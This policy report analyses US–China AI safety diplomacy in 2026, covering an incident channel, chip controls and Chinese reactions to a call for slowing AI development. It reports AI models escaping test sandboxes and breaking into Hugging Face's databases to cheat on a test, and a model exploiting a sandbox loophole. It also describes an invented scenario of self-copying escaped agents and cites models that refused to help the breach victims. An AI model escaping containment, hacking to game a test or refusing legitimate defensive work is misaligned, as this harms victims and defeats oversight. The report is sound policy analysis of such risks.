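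The two governments moved faster on trade. In May they also chartered a Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November and was planning a session of its agricultural working group, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Six months after the same summit, neither government had published anything equivalent for the AI dialogue. Trade is an easier subject, and both countries have had trade ministries for decades, but the Board shows that they can build a working body quickly when they want to.

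Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details about their content or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulating AI would help China win. But he had told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

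His guardrails may be the same thing as the dialogue and the channel, or as the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described the same day. It is too early to treat the guardrails as a separate agreement.

### The summit with Russia

Trump, Xi and Putin met together for the first time on 19 November, also in Shenzhen. Their four-point declaration does not mention AI. They promised to reform the UN, increase supplies of refined petroleum, oppose abuses of jurisdiction by the International Criminal Court, and hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)).

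The leaders may have discussed AI without recording it, but Russia has no recorded part in the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Neither would cover an AI agent that reached Russian servers from the United States or China.

The three countries could also use the nuclear dialogue to extend the Lima promise on human control to Russia, which told the General Assembly in 2025 that nuclear-armed states should discuss such matters mainly among themselves. China may be reluctant. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) argues that three-way nuclear negotiations are neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's arsenal is far smaller than the other two countries'. But China could make a promise like the one in Lima without giving up that position.

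### Geneva and 2026 compared

| | Geneva, 2024 | Talks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Senior officials from the White House and foreign ministries | Presidents, the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier |
| Agenda | Each side's approach to AI risk, Chinese misuse of AI, American chip limits | Incidents, testing, military decisions, intellectual property |
| Output | Two readouts | A dialogue and a channel announced by the White House; no published joint text on AI |
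| Follow-up | No second round | Leaders' discussion in Shenzhen; no known session of specialists |

The most obvious change is that the talks now involve more senior people. Xi and Trump can order their ministries to cooperate, which Yang and Chhabra could not. But the leaders met for only an hour in Shenzhen, and Bessent and He, who prepared the subject in New York, are economic negotiators. This may help, since the two speak often and want the wider relationship to stay calm. It also ties AI safety to bargaining over tariffs and soybeans. If trade talks broke down, the same two men would have to protect the incident channel while imposing penalties on each other's countries.

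The agenda has become more practical. In Geneva in 2024, each side explained its approach, while in 2026 the Americans asked for warnings about particular incidents. A channel for such warnings would have sounded speculative in 2024. The events of summer 2026 are the most likely reason for the change. By September, AI agents built in the United States had broken into real companies, and a Chinese model had got past the limits of a test environment.

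The Biden administration wanted international agreement on safe AI and invited allies to join. Trump rejects that approach but objects less to a deal between two leaders. He was also under pressure at home. KJZZ reports that he made the guardrails announcement after growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

China's TC260 had published three versions of its framework since the Geneva talks, and they became increasingly specific about loss of control. Chinese companies had also narrowed the gap with the leading American companies, which gave the US government more reason to ask about their testing.

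China's position in the talks changed less than its domestic guidance did. It still talks about human control in general terms and leaves the specific proposals to the Americans. This is weak evidence about its level of concern, because American companies build the most capable models and caused most of the known incidents, so China could expect to receive more warnings through the channel than it gave, at least at first. A Chinese proposal to report escapes from its own laboratories would be stronger evidence.

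### Chips and copied models

The United States has kept tightening its chip controls. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump then said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, and Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

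Washington has also stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies copy American models through distillation, in which developers send a strong model large numbers of questions and train a weaker one on the answers. On 8 September, twelve days before the New York meeting, three American agencies including the National Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless".

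The dispute complicates plans to cooperate on testing. To check an American model for deception, a Chinese evaluator would have to send it thousands of questions and record the answers, which could look like distillation to the company that runs it. The governments could exchange written methods without touching each other's models, but then neither could confirm how the other's models behave. Many Chinese models are open, so Americans can already test them without permission.

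Experts disagree on whether the United States should loosen chip export controls in return for a safety agreement with China. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider it. Paul Triolo does not propose an exchange but warns that publicly describing Chinese progress as dependent on theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. Domino Theory reports both views. The Trump administration takes the opposite view. Bessent told CNBC that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

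The argument for easing US chip controls in exchange for Chinese cooperation is that China has asked for relief since 2023 and would probably concede something to get it. The argument against is that more chips would help Chinese companies train the systems that both governments say they worry about, and Washington could not easily take the chips back if China stopped cooperating. Without a concession on chips, the two governments are more likely to agree on an incident channel than on inspections or limits on training, because a warning about an escaped agent is useful to both sides.

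Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States appears to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. That is a fair description of American policy, and Bessent has said nearly the same. The policy gives China a reason to keep talking, since the risks could harm China too, but also a reason to reveal as little as possible about its laboratories.

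The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. China broke off nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over an unrelated dispute, and it could break off the AI dialogue too if the truce ended badly.

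## How Beijing reacted to the 2026 incidents and calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real companies, and in September three of the best-known leaders of American AI firms called for slower development. Chinese regulators responded to the incidents by writing about runaway agents in more detail than before. But Beijing rejected the American proposal and did not order its own developers to slow down.

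### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into some of its internal databases over a weekend, taking tens of thousands of actions, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Five days later OpenAI announced that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, were responsible, according to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models internally when they gained access to the internet and searched Hugging Face's systems for a way to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's engineers asked leading American models for help, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim describing an attack from an attacker. The engineers then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the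 Chinese company Zhipu AI, which they could run on their own machines.

### Official reactions to the incidents

No Chinese ministry appears to have commented on the break-in immediately. Xi's Shanghai speech, which called for better measures to prevent loss of control, came one day after Hugging Face's disclosure and four days before OpenAI admitted its part. Xi did not yet know about OpenAI's failure, so he could not have been using it to embarrass the United States.

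By September Chinese regulators were treating AI escapes from test environments as a danger for China too. Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about them on 1 September, and TC260 described them in its new framework two weeks later. TC260 writes for Chinese developers, so it probably included these American failures because Chinese developers might repeat them.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more worried about foreign governments than about AI escaping human control. *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in an essay published on 13 September, he warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. He also accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back others. Still, he wanted China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing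 AI risks, and Kendra Schaefer says on the Trivium China Podcast that he also addressed some existential risks. Chen's ministry is responsible for catching spies, so it has more reason to build defences against foreign attackers than to look for a Chinese AI agent that has escaped. But both tasks would need some of the same network monitoring.

### State media on the break-in

State media commented sooner and with much less restraint. On 22 July a Global Times columnist called the break-in an unprecedented loss-of-control accident and said China had come to the rescue. He compared it to the film *The Terminator* and used it to answer an OpenAI executive who had said China's increasingly powerful open models would cause technology to escape control. He added that many foreign internet users disagreed with the executive and argued that Chinese open models give the public a weapon against the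 abuse of technology.

Those users have a point about defence, since Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without anyone else approving its request. But attackers can also use open models without approval. The columnist did not discuss whether a Chinese model might behave as OpenAI's had.

Other Chinese commentators were more cautious. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that some focused on the threat such models pose and on how Chinese organisations should respond. On 5 August the state-run China News Service published advice for the public under a headline warning of AI that acts on its own initiative. To follow that advice, readers would have had to think about their own AI tools, many of them Chinese.

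### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to "pace" the development of frontier models. He predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless researchers slowed down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

Amodei wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China, but warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's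 China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*.

Even a slowdown that treated both countries equally would favour the leader. In an invented example, American developers make one unit of progress a month, Chinese developers make one and a half, and China starts six units behind. China would catch up in 12 months. If both sides halved their speed, it would need 24 months, and if both stopped, it would never catch up. If chip controls slowed Chinese developers to the American pace, China would stay behind even without a pause. A Chinese official reading the essay would almost certainly notice this problem.

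In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and called AI a "core sovereignty capability".

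Washington later gave Chinese sceptics another argument. Trump rejected the slowdown within days, but in November his administration limited remote access to chips, one of the measures Amodei wanted against China.

### The foreign ministry's two answers

On 14 September a Reuters journalist asked the foreign ministry about the call for a slowdown and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American national security. Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Associated Press translation) would only disrupt global AI governance.

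"Fearmongering" is a loose translation of Guo's phrase *weixie xushi* (威胁叙事), which appears in the Chinese text reprinted by Sina. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* translates it more literally as "threat narratives". When Chinese diplomats complain of such narratives, they usually mean talk of a threat from China, so Guo was probably rejecting the claim that China is dangerous. English readers may instead think he was dismissing the danger of AI.

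Guo was clearer the next day, when a Bloomberg journalist asked him to elaborate. He said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve measures against loss of control. He cited TC260's new framework and argued that a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution by themselves. He did not say whether AI development should slow down. The journalist also asked about biological weapons, and Guo only promised in general terms to prevent misuse.

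Guo wanted safeguards to develop as fast as the technology, while Amodei wanted to hold the technology back until safeguards were ready. Guo's approach works only if regulators can move fast enough. TC260 revises its framework once a year, which may not be often enough given its own warning that AI is accelerating its own development.

On the economic side of the dispute, the commerce ministry defended distillation as a method many AI companies use and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

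### The charge of self-interest

Chinese newspapers attacked Amodei's motives. *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook", and *China Daily* described the campaign as a "self-serving bid for profit". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes *China Daily*'s allegation that the campaign aimed to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. *China Daily* also compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

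Chinese experts developed the argument in *Global Times*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei had a reason to want restrictions on Chinese open models because they were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have strong incentives to portray AI as more powerful and dangerous than it is. He argued that a company gains political importance and a higher valuation when it seems to control the fate of civilisation.

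Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. But a slowdown would also delay Anthropic's own models, and a warning can be true even if the company profits from it. Thorbecke notes in The Korea Times that Anthropic disclosed fears of existential danger in the prospectus for its share offering. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the disclosure is poor evidence that Anthropic was trying to excite investors.

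The newspapers did not deny that AI could escape control. *Global Times* argued that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. *China Daily* ended its article by supporting the planned US–China dialogue on AI safety.

Xiao distrusts Amodei but still takes the danger seriously. Ten days before her remarks appeared, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy republished an article of hers from *Foreign Policy*. In it, she argued that China and the United States were beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. She noted that DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and Zhipu AI co-founder Tang Jie had recently spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence and the need for safety evaluation.

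### Concern inside Chinese companies

Eric Xu of Huawei questioned whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, according to a Reuters report that Thorbecke quotes. He thought Chinese firms might have to speed up to encounter that risk, though he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips and would profit if they sped up. Still, his remark suggests that a Chinese executive can accept the American warnings as sincere and see them as a reason to go faster.

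Thorbecke also reports that a DeepSeek paper co-authored by Liang warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", but she quotes only that word. Software engineers often call a program untrusted just because nobody has verified it, and they limit its permissions as a precaution. Liang and his colleagues may have meant the word in this sense, so the paper is weaker evidence of concern about loss of control than the quotation suggests.

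A better reason to doubt Xu's view is that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox during its cybersecurity test in August. Thorbecke mentions no damage outside the test. But OpenAI's models also began their attack on Hugging Face by leaving a test environment, so at least one Chinese model could already do part of what Xu thought might lie ahead.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose work Thorbecke cites, argues that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If so, Xu's impression that the risks are still distant could be due as much to this difference in terms as to the state of the technology.

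Competition makes it hard for any one Chinese company to be cautious on its own. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China, and Thorbecke writes that the industry has been putting significantly more resources into agents. A developer that paused to investigate a suspicious result could lose customers to hundreds of others, and only the government could make them all pause.

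### Three explanations

Beijing warned about loss of control and rejected a slowdown in the same week. Each explanation below can account for both, but they predict different behavior later.

| Explanation | What Beijing would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It shares the concern but rejects limits that would freeze its lag | Tighten safety rules that let Chinese firms catch up, and accept wider limits in return for chips or parity | Rejecting a slowdown that applied to the leading country first |
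| It treats the concern mainly as an American tactic | Criticise the warnings abroad and do little at home | Costly safety rules for Chinese laboratories that no foreigner had asked for |
| It will act once a Chinese system causes harm | Keep guidance voluntary until an accident, then regulate quickly | Strict limits on frontier laboratories before any accident |

Schaefer's view is closest to the idea that China shares the concern but wants to catch up. She thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem, which fits Guo's two answers well. Her view also helps explain Beijing's attachment to open models, which she describes as a geopolitical position. According to figures from her podcast, roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face (those made by adapting an existing model) now start from a Chinese one. China would lose some of the influence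 this gives it if it restricted open release.

If Beijing shared the concern and objected only to the terms, it could propose better ones. For example, it could suggest that developers above a certain capability slow down first, which would mainly affect American companies. No Chinese official is known to have made such an offer, and Guo referred the question to the UN.

The newspapers and the security minister treated American warnings largely as a tactic, but TC260 warned Chinese developers about models that escape or deceive their testers. The committee had listed loss of control as a risk two years before Amodei's essay, so it was not simply answering him. A government that thought the danger was an American invention would also not need to tell its own engineers how to limit an agent's permissions. A sceptic could reply that the framework is voluntary and makes China look responsible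 without giving up much.

The idea that Beijing is waiting for an accident fits both the voluntary framework and Xu's remark that Chinese firms may not yet feel the risk, and it has a precedent in high-speed rail. After two trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011 and killed 40 people, the government lowered train speeds and suspended approvals for new lines, even though it had spent years promoting high-speed rail as a national achievement, much as it now promotes AI. Officials also had part of the wreckage buried at the site, which led many Chinese to suspect a cover-up. Schaefer's prediction of secrecy after a major AI incident is consistent with that response.

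The precedent applies only partly to AI. Investigators could see where the trains had crashed, and railway managers could order every train in the country to slow down. After an AI accident, regulators might not know which model was responsible, and they could not recall a model that had been released openly.

The most likely explanation combines two of these. Chinese regulators probably believe that AI could escape control, while the leadership sees falling further behind as the more immediate danger and will not change its mind until a Chinese system hurts someone. Suspicion of American motives makes the refusal easier to defend in public, and some officials, perhaps including Chen, may be more suspicious than the regulators are. An American offer to slow down without new chip controls would be a good test of this explanation, but Washington has not made one.

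### Washington's refusal

Trump rejected the slowdown more bluntly than Beijing did. On 13 September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the next day he called efforts to slow development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Beijing's supporters feared instead that a slowdown would keep China behind.

A government's refusal to slow down is weak evidence of whether it believes in the danger. Suppose a government values a joint slowdown at 10, racing alone at 7, a race between both countries at 4 and slowing down alone at 0. It would prefer a joint slowdown, but would still do better to race unless it thought the other side was at least 57% likely to slow down too. Neither Trump nor Xi had grounds for such confidence in September 2026, since the other's government was publicly rejecting the idea.

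The Trump administration had nevertheless restrained American companies over a specific risk. In June it used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could bypass Fable's cyber safeguards, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). It also initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards. These steps restricted American developers more than anything Beijing is known to have imposed on a Chinese developer over frontier risks. But the administration was worried about people misusing the models, and its steps did not prevent OpenAI's agents from escaping from an internal test the following month.

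The break-in, an attack by AI agents that had escaped their developer, did not persuade American supporters of faster development to slow down either. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, used it to argue that American developers should not restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. The *Global Times* columnist had also blamed rigid American safeguards for Hugging Face's difficulties, and both men drew a lesson about competition between the two countries.

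Washington's response only partly supports the idea that governments act only after suffering harm. Two months after American AI agents attacked an American company, the president still refused to slow development. He began speaking of "joint guardrails" with China in November, after technology outages had increased at home. If Beijing responds in the same way, one damaging incident at a Chinese company may not change its policy.

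## What the stated positions would produce in an emergency

Suppose some AI agents escape from a test environment at an American laboratory one weekend. By Sunday they have copied themselves to rented servers in several countries, including 300 servers in China and 40 in Russia. They are using an unfixed flaw in common server software to break into other networks for more computing power, and a hospital in Ohio has lost access to its patient records. The laboratory tells the US government, which asks Beijing and Moscow for help.

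This case is invented, but parts of it have happened. OpenAI's agents left a test environment before attacking Hugging Face, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. The table shows what China and Russia could use at each step of a response.

| Step | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the warning | Incident channel with no published contact | Older US–Russia links for nuclear and cyber crises |
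| Check that it is true | National computer emergency response centre | The security service's centre for computer incidents |
| Share technical facts | A 2025 plan favours sharing, but domestic laws restrict it | No known AI text |
| Shut down machines | Wide legal powers, with no duty to use them for a foreign government | The same |
| Report back | A 2015 promise on cybercrime that has fallen out of use | No known text |

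### Receiving the warning

China has accepted the incident channel in writing. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry statement that the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", although Xinhua's readouts do not mention it. Bessent said in November that each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. In this case, therefore, Washington would have to notify Beijing.

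EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, pointed out that it is less clear who would answer an alert or what would happen after it. If the number of infected servers doubled every six hours, 300 servers would become 4,800 during a day spent looking for the right official.

American officials could also try military channels. US and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. But Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two sides made little use of it after agreeing in November 2023 to restore it. American officials would be least likely to get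 an answer during a dispute over Taiwan, when Chinese officials would also be quickest to mistake an accident for an attack.

### Checking that it is true

Chinese technicians could check for themselves whether the agents existed. If the Americans sent the addresses of the 300 servers, China's national computer emergency response centre could ask the cloud companies to examine them within hours. The centre issued version 2.0 of the AI safety framework jointly with TC260, and version 3.0 describes agents that escape from tests, so its staff should know what to look for.

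No published Chinese text explains how to distinguish an escaped agent from one that a foreign government sent on purpose. On a server in Guizhou, both would look like American software using stolen passwords. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". China's ministry of state security, whose minister already distrusts advanced American models, would probably join the investigation.

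The technicians would want the agents off Chinese servers in either case, so disbelief would not stop them from cleaning the machines where they had found agents. It would affect how hard they searched for more, whether they told the Americans what they found, and whether Beijing retaliated.

### Sharing technical facts

The Americans would need logs showing where the agents went after they reached China. The Chinese would need to know how to recognise the agents and which flaw they were using. China's 2025 Action Plan asks countries to share information about threats, and an official who wanted to help could cite it.

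Chinese law makes this harder. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Another rule from the same year forbids people who discover software flaws from sharing undisclosed details with foreigners other than the product's maker. If a Chinese cloud company found that the agents were using a second unknown flaw, it could not tell the laboratory unless officials approved an exception, and China has published no fast procedure for approving one.

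American officials would hesitate too. Details of the unfixed flaw would help Chinese spies get into American networks, and a full description of the agents could reveal how the laboratory built them. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Washington could limit its first message to server addresses and the names of files that the agents leave behind. Chinese technicians could look for these without running any American software, and the list would reveal little about the model.

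### Shutting down machines

China's government has the power to switch off 300 servers. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council can approve temporary limits on communications across a whole region. But no Chinese law obliges officials to use these powers when a foreign government asks.

The closest thing to such a duty is a voluntary international norm. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that states should respond to appropriate requests to reduce malicious computer activity from their territory against another country's critical infrastructure. The norm fits an escaped AI agent poorly, because "malicious" implies that somebody meant harm. A Chinese official could still treat a request about an escaped agent as appropriate, since the norm is meant to protect the victim.

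If the agents were also attacking Chinese hospitals, Beijing would not need a norm to persuade it to shut down the servers they run on. The decision would be harder if the agents caused no trouble in China and used Chinese servers only to attack the United States. Chinese cloud customers would then lose service mainly for the benefit of Americans. China's general statements on human control would support a shutdown, but they don't indicate how much disruption Beijing would accept on another country's behalf.

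### Reporting back

One surviving copy could restart the outbreak, so the US government would need to know which servers China had cleaned. In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would respond promptly to requests about malicious cyber activity and update each other on the results of investigations "as appropriate". The regular talks that supported the agreement stopped after 2017. Reviving the agreement and extending it to AI agents would be easier than writing a new one, although the same doubt about the word "malicious" would need to be resolved.

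The Americans could not fully verify an all-clear from Beijing. They could watch whether attacks from the 300 known addresses stopped, but copies might remain on servers they had never identified.

### Whether to believe the warning

Beijing and Washington could agree completely that loss of control is dangerous and still disagree about whether to trust a particular warning. Their agreement is no evidence that AI agents have escaped, or that whoever gives the warning wants only to stop them. A false alarm might even be a good way to exploit a government known to fear runaway AI, because that government would be more willing to shut down machines or open its logs.

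A sincere warning can also be wrong. In spring 2026 Washington and Beijing came close to war over a false intelligence report that an AI system had written, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that escaped agents would do 100 units of damage in China if nobody stopped them, and that shutting down the suspect servers would prevent this but lose China 20 units of business. Washington, which issued the warning, also asks for the servers' logs. If the warning is a trick, American spies will use the logs to do another 60 units of damage. China would then lose 100 units by ignoring a genuine warning, 20 by acting on a genuine one, and 80 by acting on a false one. It would lose nothing by ignoring a false one. Beijing therefore does better by acting only if it thinks the warning is more than 50% likely to be genuine.

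If Washington asked only for the shutdown, the harm from acting on a false warning would fall from 80 to 20, and Beijing would need to be only 20% sure the warning was true before acting on it. The table also includes a case in which Beijing expects twice as much damage from the agents.

| Washington's request | Belief needed if damage is 100 | Belief needed if damage is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the servers and share the logs | 50% | 31% |
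| Shut down the servers only | 20% | 10% |

If the Chinese government thought the warning was 25% likely to be genuine, it would refuse the larger request and accept the smaller one in both columns. Greater fear of runaway AI makes Beijing more willing to act, but in this example Washington gains more by making the smaller request.

Evidence can change how likely the Chinese think it is that the warning is genuine. Suppose Chinese technicians see the same agents attacking American hospitals, and judge this nine times as likely if the accident is real as if the warning is a trick. The odds that the warning is genuine rise from 1:3 to 3:1, a probability of 75%, which is enough for either request. The Americans should therefore begin with facts that the Chinese can check. They could also make their warnings more credible beforehand by sending accurate ones about small incidents, when a mistake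 would do little harm.

### Russia

Russia has no known AI-specific channel with Washington. The two countries' publicly reported contacts on AI are about business. Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for investment and economic cooperation, said in June 2026 that cooperation with the United States on AI might begin in a year, according to Interfax. In October he said that the two countries were discussing joint data centres for AI, according to the Russian news service NSN, and on 27 November he said that both the United States and China were interested in joint projects, according to Vedomosti. Such projects might help engineers get to know each other, but a shared data centre would also be another way for an escaped agent to get into Russia.

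The leaders discussed the danger in Shenzhen, although their joint declaration leaves it out. According to Prime, Putin said afterwards that everyone at the three-way meeting had broadly agreed to pay attention to some uses of AI to prevent security threats, but he did not mention a procedure. Xi called at the same meeting for open communication channels and ways to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, but this was general advice on relations between major powers.

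Washington would have to rely on older links. It has had a hotline with Moscow since 1963, and under a 1987 agreement the two governments set up nuclear risk reduction centres in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. War on the Rocks notes that they extended the centres' work to cyber crises in 2013. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election, so there is at least a precedent for using it for a message about computers. But Obama was accusing Russia, while in this case Washington would be admitting an American failure and asking for a favour. It is also unclear how well the links work after more than four years of war in Ukraine.

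The message would then have to reach people who could examine the servers, most likely at the National Coordination Centre for Computer Incidents. The centre, created by the FSB, Russia's main security service, collects reports of attacks on critical infrastructure. Russia could act on what it found, because a 2019 law lets the communications regulator take central control of internet traffic in an emergency.

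Russia might still refuse, because an American list of Russian servers to switch off would sound much like the foreign "button" that Putin has warned about. The United States could answer that Russians would carry out the shutdown themselves. It would help to send the addresses first, let the FSB's experts find the agents, and only then discuss a shutdown. Even a successful exchange might not last, because Russia can easily leave a voluntary arrangement. In 2023 it stopped sharing data on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

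China could help convince Russian officials that the threat is real. The two countries agreed in 2024 to consult regularly on AI, so Chinese diplomats should know whom to call in Moscow. They could confirm that China had found the same agents on its own servers and describe how it removed them. Russian officials would probably trust this more than anything from Washington.

China could not easily pass on what the Americans had told it in confidence. If details of the unfixed flaw reached Russian military hackers, Washington would tell Beijing much less next time. No published text on the incident channel covers sharing with third countries. China also could not order a shutdown in Russia or vouch for American motives that it also doubted. Washington would do better to warn both governments directly and ask Beijing to confirm the facts to Moscow.

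### If a Chinese model escaped

Now suppose the laboratory is in Hangzhou. An unreleased model escapes from an internal test, and copies reach servers in California and Germany without damaging anything in China. China's reporting rules probably wouldn't require anyone to tell the CAC, so Beijing might first hear of the escape from a foreign victim.

If the laboratory did tell the CAC, several agencies would have a say in what happened next. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China divides oversight of AI among the CAC, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency, the science ministry and others, and has no central body for AI safety. The foreign ministry and the security services would also want a say. Each could delay a warning, and none clearly has the authority to send one alone.

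As Bessent describes the channel, China would have to notify the United States promptly because the model was Chinese. But no published Chinese text specifies a case in which Beijing must warn a foreign government about an AI system. An official who wanted to notify Washington could cite Xi, who told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should strengthen contacts and coordination to prevent AI security risks, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Officials could also justify waiting by saying that the investigation was not finished.

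Beijing would have good reasons to stay quiet. Admitting the escape would support American arguments for tighter chip controls, and foreign investigators might learn how capable the model was. But American investigators might trace the agents to Hangzhou anyway and assume that China had sent them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that admitting the escape does Beijing 30 units of harm, while silence does 100 if the Americans discover the truth and none if they don't. Silence then does less expected harm only if the chance of discovery is below 30%.

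The chance of discovery was not low in the summer of 2026, when foreigners reported the Kimi K3 incident. With an openly released model, however, Beijing could blame whoever had altered the copy, and discovery would do it less harm. Beijing would therefore have more reason to disclose an escape from a laboratory than a problem with an open model, although the open model might be just as dangerous.

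### What specialists want from the channel

The opening case shows why Triolo wants companies to have a domestic duty to report incidents, since Washington knew about the escape only because the laboratory chose to call. Lee and Hedlin write that some states have passed laws on reporting safety incidents, but that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report them and bills to create a federal duty have stalled in Congress. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no deadline and does not require reports to regulators. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report incidents but cannot compel companies to use them.

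The technical staff that Triolo recommends could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours a week. Even the US Commerce Department's testing centre could afford that on its budget of $15 million a year, which is about a sixth of its British counterpart's. The harder task in Beijing would be to choose the agency and let its duty officer reply to a foreigner without waiting for several ministries.

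Specialists differ on when one side should call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would likely focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's likely trigger, unauthorised access by an agent, would come earlier. In the opening case, under Triolo's trigger, Washington would call as soon as the agents broke into a server in China. Under Chan's, it might wait until the hospital in Ohio was affected.

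Chan's threshold would produce fewer calls, and officials would be more likely to take each one seriously. But the governments would lose the first hours, when the outbreak is smallest. They could use both thresholds, with technicians sending each other a routine notice of unauthorised access and senior officials calling each other once there is serious harm. They would also have to decide what else counts as an "incident". Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked whether the term would include a stolen model or a market crash.

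Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The two need different responses, since engineers can fix an accident together but will not help an attacker. But the country receiving a call may not know for several days which kind of incident it faces. The same technical staff would therefore have to take both kinds of call, establish the facts and bring in the diplomats if the evidence pointed to an attack. Sisson would make an exception for incidents that affect nuclear command or similarly critical systems, and would have the leaders of both countries told quickly.

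### How much the relationship allows

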